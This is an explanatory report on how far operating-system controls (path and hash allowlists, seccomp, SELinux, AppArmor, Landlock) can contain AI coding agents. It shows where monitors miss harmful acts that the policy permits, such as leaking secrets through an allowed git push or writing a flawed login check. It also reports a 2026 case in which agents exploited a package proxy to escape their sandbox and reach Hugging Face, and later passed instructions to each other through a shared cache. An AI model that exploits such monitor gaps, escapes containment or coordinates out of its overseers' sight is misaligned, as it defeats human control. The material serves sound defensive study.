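# Limits of executable-path and system-call monitoring for constraining what AI agents do

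## Permitted executions and the monitors that judge them

Executable-path and system-call monitoring are operating-system controls on running programs. A path check identifies the program a process is trying to start by the location of its file on disk. A system-call check examines the requests the process then makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, devices and the network. Each request, such as one to open a file or connect to a host, is a system call. Administrators have long used these controls to contain software they do not trust, and they now apply them to AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that their output starts programs, edits files and sends messages.

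Executable-path and system-call controls are attractive because they do not depend on the model behaving well. If the model makes a mistake or follows a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in a web page or file in the hope that the model will obey it), the kernel still refuses to open a forbidden file. But an agent could do a lot of damage without opening a forbidden file. A coding agent, for example, has permission to write and upload code, and it can upload bad code using the same permitted operations it uses for good code. For a monitor at this level, detecting harm when the policy allows every operation is a separate and harder problem than enforcing the policy.

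### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The harness, which is the software that passes the model's requests to the computer and returns the results, puts the user's message in a list with its own instructions and a description of the available tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the remaining steps as a short algorithm. The model reads the list and produces an output, which the harness appends to the list. If the output is a tool call, a structured request to use a tool, the harness parses it, runs the tool and appends the result. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

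A tool call might be a shell command that runs a project's tests. The call is only text until the harness passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell has the kernel create a child process, which loads the Python interpreter. Python then opens its libraries, reads the test files, writes temporary files and may contact a server, all through system calls. One command can therefore produce a very large number of system calls. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepted a coding agent's system calls and had a second language model rule on the doubtful ones. An ordinary bug-fixing task, with no attack under way, involved an average of 28,167 allow-or-refuse decisions.

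A control can be placed at several points along this path: the tool call, the start of a program, the system call, a hook deeper in the kernel, or the network. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that the place of enforcement determines which operations are visible and which effects a control can block.

The harness can check a tool call before anything runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the call, works out the state that would result, and then blocks the call or lets it through. The intent behind an action is easiest to interpret at this point, because the command is readable and often comes with the model's stated reason for it. However, the monitor has only the declared action to check. Joos and Pradel gave their agent a tool called validate_patch, which checked patches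 as advertised but also quietly deleted a system file holding group passwords. The tool call contained a harmless name and a path to a patch.

A control can next intervene when a program starts, when it receives the path of the program file and can refuse to load it. The path indicates little about what the program will do, because a Python script that deletes a file and one that runs a test both begin by starting Python.

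Once the process is running, a seccomp filter, a small program in the Linux kernel, can allow or refuse each system call based on its number and raw arguments. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks sit further inside the kernel. There, a security module can refuse an operation after the kernel has identified the file or socket involved but before the operation happens. Mandatory access control uses these hooks to enforce access rules that an administrator sets and a confined program cannot relax. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites SELinux, a Linux system of this kind, as the standard example of policy at the interface between process and kernel.

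*Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a test in which the kernel blocked a tool process from reaching any network destination except one approved gateway, over both IPv4 and IPv6 and for both connected and unconnected traffic. This tightly controls where data goes, but not what data is sent. Joos and Pradel observe that installing a package and stealing data both appear, at the system-call level, as a connection to some address on port 443, usually with encrypted content.

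A control placed further down the path from tool call to system call generally covers more actions but has less information about what they mean. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that a system call such as opening a file has a fixed binary form and specified side effects, whereas the meaning of a tool call lies in natural language that a model interprets probabilistically. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places its monitor at the outer boundary of a virtual machine, where a tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all arrive as the same file and network operations. No action escapes the monitor by taking an unusual route, but the monitor can no longer use the route as evidence.

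Christodorescu and colleagues point to browser agents as one exception to the pattern. Their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, which mean almost nothing on their own, but the lower-level web requests those clicks produce are far more informative. A monitor's usefulness depends on whether the interface it watches carries the distinction a policy needs. This is a version of what security researchers call the semantic gap.

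### What a reference monitor guarantees

The standard for judging such controls comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson took the main threat to be a "malicious user" who already has legitimate access, which is roughly the position of an agent that goes wrong. His answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of the references its user is authorized to make. One can picture the list as a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and privileges such as read, write or execute in the cells.

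Anderson set three requirements.

1. The monitor must always be invoked. If the checks stop for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a monitor that a program can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly in all cases.

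He then applied them to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

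Current agent software fails the same tests. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants of the OpenClaw type, which run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code could also tamper with the access checks. Claims that a check is "always invoked" also need to be tested by counting the paths that go through it. *Governed MCP* (2026), a single-author preprint about an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the check. A rebuilt test listed 59 paths, of which 43 went through the check, and the author withdrew the claim.

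A monitor that meets all three requirements perfectly will enforce its list, even if the list is bad. If its matrix let every user read every file, it would still pass Anderson's tests. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, stated that the mechanism "is not a model of secure computing" but a device for containing running programs, and he treated authorization, the part that represents what each user may do, as a separate component.

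Zhou and Zhang make a related separation for agents, between writing down correctly what the user permits and preserving it during execution. Their example is an agent with permission to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that merely permits sending mail, the mail service validates that credential correctly, and a message to Bob goes through. In lightly simplified notation, preservation requires

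$$\alpha(E(M(P))) \subseteq T(P)$$

where $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, $E(M(P))$ is the set of effects those controls allow, $\alpha$ translates the effects into the policy's vocabulary, and $T(P)$ is the set of effect traces that the policy permits. The message to Bob lies outside $T(P)$, so the condition fails. But $P$ appears on both sides. The condition can hold exactly while $P$ permits something disastrous, and no amount of checking the implementation against the policy would bring that to light.

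### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about whether a sandbox makes an agent safe often mix three questions:

- Does the boundary hold?
- Does the policy forbid the act?
- Can the monitor tell a harmful act that the policy permits from a harmless one?

Hempel and colleagues separate the first question from the other two. They call the first property confinement, which means that every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses is ever visible outside. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, provided the isolation layer is sound and no channels bypass it. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has defeated confinement, and the remedy is a stronger boundary.

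They call deciding which effects to release "authorization", and they claim no comparable guarantee for it. An agent under an attacker's influence can act as a "confused deputy", a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds, and several attacks on real agents needed only the permissions already in place. Authorization is difficult partly because legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look the same, and the difference may appear only later in the run.

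The obvious response is a stricter policy, which would shift some harm from the third question to the second. The two basic forms of policy are an allowlist, which permits only the actions it names, and a denylist, which blocks only the actions it names. A gap in an allowlist therefore stops legitimate work, while a gap in a denylist lets harm through.

Joos and Pradel measured both. They combined 340 attacks with real bug-fixing tasks and ran their system with the language model switched off, leaving a fixed allowlist of 60 entries. No attack succeeded, but on the same kind of task without any attack, the agent's success rate fell from 72.94% to 8.24%, or to zero counting only runs in which the agent wrote its changes into the source code. They also tested AgentSpec, an earlier system that works much like a denylist, with hand-written rules against known attack patterns. It let 28.82% of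 the attacks through, and it still obstructed ordinary work because one of its rules blocked any use of Python.

The 8.24% result probably overstates how much allowlists reduce performance in general. The list was generic, and most of the loss came from blocking writes to the project, which an administrator who knew the project would have allowed. Allowing those writes might recover much of the lost performance, but it would also permit any change to the project's code, including a malicious one.

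A permitted execution is a run in which the policy allows every program start, file access, connection and system call. The boundary has held and the policy has been followed, so only the last of the three questions remains. The monitor's task is the same whether the harm began with an injection, a mistake or some aim of the model's own. It has only its record, the information it receives about the run, which always leaves out some of what happened. A short proof confirms that if a harmful run and a harmless run leave identical records, no monitor that uses only the record can tell them apart.

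### A coding agent and four harmful acts

The mechanisms are easier to compare using a single example, a coding agent that works on one software project. Its policy lets it use a shell, Python and the version-control program git. It may read and edit the project's files, and read the system files its programs need. It may contact two places on the network: a code host, which stores the team's shared copy of the project, and a package registry, which supplies software libraries. These permissions are ordinary, and an agent with much less access could hardly do the job.

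Consider four things it might do:

- **Act A.** It starts a program that the policy forbids, such as a network scanner.
- **Act B.** It reads a credentials file outside the project, such as the user's cloud login.
- **Act C.** It pushes a secret that it may read, such as an access key in the project's test settings, to the allowed code host.
- **Act D.** It writes a deliberate flaw into a file that the user asked it to edit, such as a login check that accepts expired passwords.

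Acts A and B break the policy. A control has a specific program to match in one case and a specific file in the other, but it remains uncertain whether a given mechanism matches them reliably.

Act C breaks no rule in the policy. Git starts, reads files in the project and connects to the code host, as it does every time the agent delivers finished work. The user would object, and Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. But a policy that specifies only programs, file paths and hosts cannot express that distinction. Blocking the code host would stop the agent from delivering any work, and making the key unreadable would make the tests that need it fail.

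Even those unattractive options are unavailable for act D, because the harmful operation is a write to the same file the user wanted changed. Without permission to write to it, the agent could not do the task. The closest available measurement is from an easier case, in which Joos and Pradel tested twenty attacks where the agent wrote malicious code into a shell start-up file, which few bug fixes have any reason to touch. Their language-model judge was given the user's task, the tool call and the file's path, but not the text being written, and five of the twenty attacks succeeded. In act D, even the path gives no reason for suspicion. Joos and Pradel exclude "a suboptimal code change" that causes no direct harm from their threat model, and they concede that code that does damage only later, when another system runs it, may not appear unsafe when it is written.

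## Deciding by program path, hash or signature

Almost everything a coding agent does through its shell involves starting a program, such as Python, git or a test runner. Linux starts programs through a system call named execve, so an administrator who can set rules for execve can decide which software runs. Such a rule should stop the forbidden network scanner in act A. But it needs a way to tell programs apart, and the available methods differ in how well they work when files move or change.

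### How a program starts

When the agent runs the project's tests, the shell creates a child process, which calls execve with the path of a program file, a list of arguments and a list of environment settings. According to the Linux man-pages' *execve* (2026), the kernel then follows the path directory by directory, including any symbolic links (small files that point to other files). It returns an error if the user has no permission to search one of the directories, or if there are too many links. The file at the end of the path must be a regular file with execute permission, and it must not sit on a file system that the administrator has mounted with execution turned off.

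A security module can also block execution at this stage through an LSM hook. If nothing blocks it, the kernel checks the file's format. It loads a compiled program directly. If a script's first line names an interpreter after "#!", the kernel loads that interpreter and passes it the script's path as an argument. The new program then replaces the old one in memory. The process keeps its ID and, by default, its open files, so the man-pages warn against describing this as a new process. The policy check on the new program doesn't control access the process already has.

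A monitor at this point can record the path and the arguments. By convention the first argument is the program's filename, but the caller supplies it, so a rule should rely on the file that the kernel found instead. The other arguments can hold almost anything. A single argument can take up to 32 pages of memory, or 128 kB with 4 kB pages, which is enough for a whole Python script.

### Four ways to identify a program

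A path rule identifies a program by its location. AppArmor, the security module that Ubuntu turns on by default, normally chooses a program's rules this way. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* lists path rules as one of three types in AppLocker, an allowlisting tool for Windows. Path rules are easy to maintain because a new version of a program normally lands in the same place as the old one. But anyone who can write to that place can change what the rule allows. According to Microsoft, the Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts path rules only with a condition on file-system permissions. A coding agent normally cannot overwrite the system's copy of Python, but it can write to its project directory, so a path rule that allows every program in the project will allow every program the agent puts there.

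A hash rule identifies a file by a short fingerprint that the system computes from its contents, so it matches only one version of that file. Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* rates this as more secure than a path rule for files without a digital signature. But every security update changes the hash, and someone then has to update the rule by hand. On Linux, the background service fapolicyd, which comes with Red Hat's distributions, saves some of this work by taking its list of trusted files from the package manager.

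A publisher rule checks the digital signature that a software company puts on its files. Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create* describes a fictional bank that can use a publisher rule to allow its tellers' signed in-house program. The rule also allows later versions with the same signature, and an administrator can limit it to a particular version "and above" to block older releases. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* recommends publisher rules whenever the publisher has signed the file.

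Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) combines a hash with a signature. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a proposal on the Python developers' forum, explains that each file carries a signed hash in an extra attribute, and the kernel compares the file's contents with that hash.

SELinux uses a label attached to the file, which need not depend on the file's contents. The policy might allow programs with one label to start and refuse those with another. The label stays with a file when somebody renames or edits it, so the reliability of the decision depends on who may write to labelled files and who may change the labels.

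| Rule based on | The decision depends on | Changes it survives | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Where the file is | Any change to the contents | Low, if the location is safe from untrusted writers |
| Hash | The exact contents | Moving or renaming | A new entry for every version |
| Publisher's signature | Who released the file | Moving, renaming, and updates from the same publisher | Low for signed software; unsigned software needs another kind of rule |
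| Security label | An attribute that the policy assigns | Renaming, and edits by anyone the policy lets write | Correct labels across the whole system |

Microsoft now gives AppLocker only security fixes and recommends App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, instead. Administrators using the newer tool must still decide how to identify a program. If they choose well, they could be confident that the Python that starts is the one the distributor released. In the coding agent's case, however, there was little reason to doubt that Python was genuine.

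### Approved programs that follow any instructions

Python and the shell are interpreters, programs whose behaviour comes from the text they are given. A build tool is similar, since it reads a project file and runs the commands in it. A hash can verify every byte of an interpreter without restricting which script it runs.

The kernel has trouble controlling scripts because the interpreter runs them. Python opens and reads the script file, much as a program would open a text document, and then carries out the instructions inside its own memory. *Closing the script execution control gap* (Salaün, 2024) explains that the kernel can only control access to resources it manages, while the interpreters that execute scripts have no information about the system's security policy. A script started directly as a program goes through execve and gets the full check. When the same script is passed to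 Python as an argument, only Python gets that check. According to the Python forum proposal, IMA would therefore catch a modified copy of Python and a modified script started directly, but it does not cover scripts passed to the interpreter, imported modules or code typed at Python's prompt.

One response is to leave the interpreters off the allowlist. Microsoft recommends blocking certain legitimate interpreters and build tools on Windows unless the business absolutely needs them. This is sensible for a bank teller's computer, but it does not help much with a coding agent, which needs such tools to do its work.

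The other response is to make the interpreter enforce the policy on its scripts. Windows does this with script hosts such as PowerShell, which runs approved scripts with all its features and others in a restricted mode. The operating system depends on the host to enforce the policy correctly, and Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* warns that the log may record a script as "blocked" when the host has not completely stopped it. A monitor that reads only this log could therefore count partly successful attacks as failures.

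### AT_EXECVE_CHECK and the interpreter's cooperation

Linux gained a similar arrangement in version 6.14, when the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'* added the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag for execveat, a close relative of execve. An interpreter can call execveat with this flag before it runs a script. The kernel then checks the file as if it were being executed, but doesn't start it. The call returns zero if the kernel would have allowed the execution and an error if not. The interpreter determines how to respond to the result.

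The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024), still current in the documentation for kernel 7.1, also defines two settings that a process can carry. SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE means that the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE means that it should refuse commands that a user types or passes as an argument. They combine as follows:

- With both off, the default, the interpreter runs everything. It should still make the call and ignore the result, because administrators can then see in the audit log what a stricter setting would have blocked.
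- With only the file restriction on, it refuses scripts that fail the check but accepts commands. This suits ordinary sessions, in which the users are trusted "(and not fooled)".
- With only the command restriction on, it runs any script file but refuses commands. This suits services whose scripts another mechanism already verifies.
- With both on, it refuses unapproved scripts and all such commands. This suits system services that have only trusted scripts to run but may have untrusted users.

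Following this list is voluntary for interpreters, because the kernel has no way to recognise that a process is an interpreter or to make it call execveat before acting on a text. An interpreter that never makes the call runs its scripts exactly as before.

Python, the interpreter that matters most to coding agents, has been slow to adopt the check. A respondent to the forum proposal doubted that the project would accept the check, partly because it would imply a promise of completeness that the project lacked the staff to make. The respondent suggested building a custom interpreter with Python's audit hooks, which let added code inspect what Python is about to do. Support in the underlying C libraries is further along. In *add execveat syscall wrapper*, Soss (2026) proposed the necessary function for musl, a small C library, at the end of June 2026. In the same discussion, Nagy (2026) pointed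 out that the more widely used glibc now exports the flag.

Even a cooperative interpreter's check covers the file only at the moment of the call. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, 2025) proposed a further flag that would stop other processes from changing a script while an interpreter was using it. Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, rejected this as "work that needs to be done in userspace", meaning in ordinary programs outside the kernel. Roberto Sassu, another developer in the discussion, reported that IMA had started using AT_EXECVE_CHECK to evaluate scripts. When an interpreter makes the call, the result can therefore depend on a signed hash as well as a permission bit.

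Even if all of this worked perfectly and every interpreter on the agent's machine took part, the scheme would suit a coding agent badly. The setting for ordinary sessions relies on the user not having been tricked. Prompt injection is a way of tricking an agent, which suggests using the strictest setting, with both restrictions on. But a harness commonly runs the model's command by passing it to a shell as an argument, and under that setting a cooperating shell would have to refuse every such call.

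According to the Linux kernel documentation, the AT_EXECVE_CHECK scheme makes sense only alongside a policy that prevents arbitrary code execution, such as "write xor execute", under which nobody can execute a file that they can also write. But a coding agent's work consists largely of editing code and then running it. If the project's files pass the check, the kernel will approve whatever the agent has just written. If they fail, the agent cannot run the tests it was supposed to fix. AT_EXECVE_CHECK is a good way to separate vetted code from unvetted code, and it would be useful for an agent that only runs a fixed set of scripts, but it cannot separate good new code from bad.

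### Living off the land

Attackers also use approved programs. Instead of bringing their own malware, they use the administration tools already on the victim's computer, which security researchers call living off the land. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that six in ten detections in 2023 indicated this approach rather than traditional malware. An allowlist does little to stop it, because the tools are on the list. Researchers have therefore tried to judge how somebody is using a program, beginning with the data available when the program starts.

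In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021) used command lines as evidence. They argued that a program's name was not enough because attackers and administrators use the same tools. For instance, a Windows program for managing certificates can also download files. Their data came from Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product, with names and other sensitive details anonymised.

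For each program start, the system joined the new process's command line to its parent's and split the result into words and punctuation marks. It turned these into vectors, lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together, which it had learned from millions of unlabelled commands. It also scored words by how strongly they indicated malicious use, on the hypothesis that certain words appear more often in malicious commands. A classifier then learned from a much smaller set of commands that security analysts had labelled. To save the analysts' time, the system repeatedly asked them to label the commands that seemed most uncertain or unusual.

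The classifier reached an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged commands that are really malicious, with recall $R$, the share of malicious commands that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is an impressive score for 2021, but F1 depends on precision, which varies with how common attacks are in the test data. A hypothetical detector that flags 96% of malicious commands and 4% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 96% on a test set that is half malicious. On a computer where one command in a thousand is malicious, about 98% of its alarms would be false. These are not Ongun and colleagues' error rates, but they illustrate why a high F1 on labelled commands does not establish that a detector is usable on a machine where nearly everything is harmless.

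Filar and French (2020), in *ProblemChild*, put more weight on which program started which. A word processor that starts a command shell is suspicious even if both programs are ordinary. Their classifier used the names of the parent and child, the text of the arguments, how long the process lasted, its signature and privileges, and whether parent and child ran as different users. It gave each pair a probability $w$ of being malicious, which they then adjusted for how common the pair was locally:

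$$s = w(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the pair's prevalence on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair with $w=0.8$ scores 0.72 if it is rare ($p=0.1$) but only 0.04 if it is among the most common ($p=0.95$). The system grouped connected program starts and flagged a group if its highest score reached a threshold. Filar and French set the threshold at 0.38, which kept the false positive rate below 3%.

The ProblemChild classifier was trained on three days of process data from its developers' own company and on attacks they had staged. The main trial used a recorded exercise in which testers imitated APT3, a hacking group associated with the Chinese state. ProblemChild reduced about 50,000 program starts to 40 suspicious groups of roughly four to six events each and recognised several of the attack sequences. It completely missed three techniques, including remote desktop access and the creation of new accounts.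 The paper acknowledges that nobody was doing ordinary work on the machines during the exercise, which made the attackers unrealistically easy to spot.

### Agents that write a new script for each task

Neither Ongun and colleagues nor Filar and French tested commands from AI agents, so whether their methods transfer is untested. They might, because coding agents usually need a fairly small set of programs, and a strange combination, such as a test runner that starts a mail program, might stand out more than it would on a person's computer. Detecting such combinations could usefully supplement an allowlist that has grown too broad.

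Monitoring command lines is likely to work much less well for scripts that agents write themselves. The command line of a misused administration tool often shows the misuse, because the attacker has to make the tool do something unusual. When an agent writes and runs a script, the command line might contain only the word "python" and a filename that the agent made up. In one version of their method, Ongun and colleagues replaced any word that appeared only once in the data with a generic marker for rare words, and many such filenames would be replaced in the same way. Their better version could handle unfamiliar words by looking at fragments of them, but here it would be analysing the spelling of a filename rather than the contents of the script.

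Sometimes the agent passes its whole script as an argument to the command. The classifier then receives the code and has a better chance of classifying it correctly. But it would need training on programs instead of administrators' commands, and it would in effect be a content monitor that gets its content from execve.

ProblemChild's errors also suggest that it would work poorly on coding agents. Most of its false alarms came from one administrator's machine that used scripts for updates and automation, much as such agents do. Most of the attacks it missed consisted of a single program start followed by file, registry and network activity. An agent's Python script follows the same pattern, since Python starts once and everything else happens inside it. The prevalence adjustment would make a malicious script even harder to detect. A shell starting Python is about the most common parent-child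 pair on a machine running a coding agent, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the score close to zero whatever the script did.

More recent work has mostly added to the problem. Oesch and colleagues list Ongun and colleagues' classifier and ProblemChild among existing methods, then consider malware that has a language model write its harmful code at run time, so the code is absent from the original file. They suggest defences, including logging and filtering the model's prompts and outputs, which requires monitoring much more than the program's launch. They report no detection scores for any of these defences.

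### Acts A to D at the program start

Act A is the case this control handles well. The scanner is not on the allowlist, so the kernel refuses to start it whether the list uses paths, hashes, signatures or labels. However, an approved interpreter could still do similar work, and preventing that requires separate limits on network access.

In act B the agent reads the cloud credentials file with a program it is allowed to run. The check on the program finishes before the program opens the file, so only a rule about the file itself can help. A command-line monitor could detect the file's path if it appears in the arguments, but Python can read a file whose path isn't on its command line.

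In act C, git's path, hash, signature and label are all correct, and its arguments can be the same whether or not the files contain the secret. Act D may not start a program. Many harnesses have a built-in tool for editing files, and when the agent uses it to write the flawed login check, the harness makes the change from its own running process without calling execve.

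## Mandatory access control over files, processes and network ports

To keep Python from accessing the user's cloud credentials, an administrator needs a rule about the file that stores them. While a process runs, mandatory access control applies rules to each file it opens, each other process it tries to interfere with and each network port it connects to.

Every decision depends on a subject (the process making the request), an object (the file, process or port it wants to use) and an operation (read, write, connect and so on). In symbols,

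$$d(s, o, a) = \text{allow} \iff (\ell(s), \ell(o), a) \in P$$

where $\ell$ gives the label or path by which the policy identifies a subject or object, and $P$ is the set of permitted combinations. Ordinary Linux file permissions take a similar form, but a file's owner can change them, and an agent running under the user's account has the owner's powers. Under mandatory access control the administrator fixes $P$, and the agent cannot add to it. A request has to pass both checks.

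The text that a process writes is not one of the function's arguments. If an agent writes a correct login check to a file and later writes a broken one to the same file, $s$, $o$ and $a$ are the same for both writes, so the decision must be the same.

### One rule in three systems

Suppose an administrator wants to let the coding agent read and edit the project's files, keep it from accessing the cloud credentials in the user's home directory, and limit its connections to port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The policies below are simplified, and a working policy would also have to cover libraries, temporary files and much else.

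SELinux's main mechanism is type enforcement. Every process and every file has a type, and the policy lists which types of process may do what to which types of object:

```
allow agent_t project_t:file { open read write };
allow agent_t http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
```

The first line lets processes of type agent_t open, read and write files of type project_t. The kernel refuses access to the credentials file because it has a different type, which no line allows agent_t to access. The second line permits connections to ports of type http_port_t, which in the standard policy includes 443 and a few other web ports. SELinux cannot distinguish two files that share a type. The administrator could give the login module its own type, but cannot give separate types to parts of a file.

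AppArmor uses paths:

```
profile coding-agent {
  /home/user/project/** rw,
  deny /home/user/.cloud/** rw,
  network inet stream,
}
```

The two asterisks cover everything below the project directory. AppArmor denies access to any file that no rule covers, so the "deny" line is redundant here, but it would still apply if someone later added a broader rule. Moving a file can change which rule covers it. The traditional network rule specifies a kind of connection, here TCP over IPv4, but not a port, so this profile is looser than the administrator wanted.

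Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict itself and everything it starts afterwards. A harness can therefore confine an agent's commands without an administrator's help. This stretches the definition of mandatory access control, but the confined processes still cannot relax the rules. The harness sets them through system calls, which in outline amount to this:

```
restrict: reading files, writing files, TCP connections
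permit:   reading and writing beneath /home/user/project
permit:   TCP connections to port 443
```

Landlock gained TCP rules in Linux 6.7, but they specify only a port, not an address. Web servers everywhere listen on port 443, so a rule allowing connections to that port barely limits where data can go. To restrict the agent to its code host and package registry, a sandbox has to block direct connections and send the traffic through a proxy that checks the destination.

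SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock can restrict access to a file but not to a particular passage in it, and they can restrict connections but not the messages sent over them. An administrator therefore cannot write a rule such as "may edit the login module but must keep the expiry check" or "may push to the code host but must leave out the test key".

### A limit on the worst case

These rules are crude, but they support a strong claim. Let $R(P)$ be the set of runs that are possible under policy $P$, and $H(r)$ the harm done in run $r$. Then for any agent at all,

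$$H(r) \le \max_{r' \in R(P)} H(r')$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the model's intentions. A cleverer or more hostile model may come closer to the maximum but cannot exceed it, provided the kernel enforces the rules correctly and no channel bypasses them. Removing the cloud credentials from $R(P)$ makes one kind of bad run impossible, rather than just rarer, as training the model to behave well would.

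Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) makes a similar argument. It divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. Safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with the agent's access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company therefore tries to set a hard boundary around what the agent can reach. For example, credentials kept outside the sandbox can't leak from it, no matter who or what tries to take them.

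Anthropic builds that boundary differently in different products. According to a summary by the software developer Willison (2026), its coding agent Claude Code uses Seatbelt when it runs locally on a Mac and Bubblewrap on Linux. Seatbelt is Apple's kernel-enforced policy system. Bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the machine in which files left out of the view do not exist, so it is not mandatory access control in the strict sense. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs in a full virtual machine.

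OpenAI's coding agent Codex took a comparable approach on Linux in 2025, using Landlock to limit file writes and a seccomp filter to cut off the network. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) groups the built-in sandboxes of both coding agents with the many that rely on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation. His own sandbox for Macs runs the agent in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. He treats the agent as the adversary, whether a prompt injection or the model's own error turned it hostile.

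The limit only helps people who turn it on. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited them from his professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and he calls the result anecdotal. Even so, it is probably accurate enough to show that not everyone uses a sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the controls that the company's security testers consider mandatory. They block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the agent's workspace, and writes to configuration files. The last rule applies even inside the workspace, because programs outside the sandbox often act on those files. Access control works well for configuration files because they have known locations, ordinary tasks seldom need to change them, and a bad one could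 cause severe harm.

### The dispute over whether a well-built sandbox suffices

If the boundary fails, it no longer limits the worst an agent can do, and in 2026 some boundaries failed badly. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package proxy that was their only permitted way out of the sandbox. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

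Green's account also describes ordinary security failures. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent posting to an improvised message board and did nothing. The security team acted in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy, but then rebuilt the machine without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock all run inside the kernel, so a serious enough kernel flaw can defeat any of them.

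Many security practitioners conclude that the sandbox was bad. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks a 2025 model with published weights could have managed a similar escape and that the incident is "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such incidents were possible and had not taken basic measures to prevent them. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. His company sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Green's timeline contains much evidence for it.

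Others doubt that good configuration is enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine does not contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the virtual machine exposes too much software to attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens called for stronger sandbox mechanisms and said that a year earlier people had dismissed such work as guarding against science fiction.

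AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a position between the two. It accepts that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and blames OpenAI for not using them. But it argues that controlling agents takes more than applying thirty-year-old security methods, and it expects today's controls to fall behind unless companies invest in better ones.

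This middle position fits the evidence best. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that sandboxing cannot work, because an attack on an unpatched system reveals little about how a well-maintained one would do. The Trail of Bits finding is more worrying because it concerns a kind of sandbox that many careful people would choose. Even so, it applies to off-the-shelf sandboxes, and something better may be possible, such as a virtual machine with most of its features removed.

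Green, quoted by Willison, observes that agents running in separate sandboxes used a shared package cache to pass instructions to one another, and that the agents that read them acted differently as a result. Green points out that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. If the policy allows agents to read and send email, an instruction could spread from one agent to the next without any process crossing a boundary.

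### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from an article that Norm Hardy published in 1988 about a Fortran compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and used the authority it had from one on behalf of the other.

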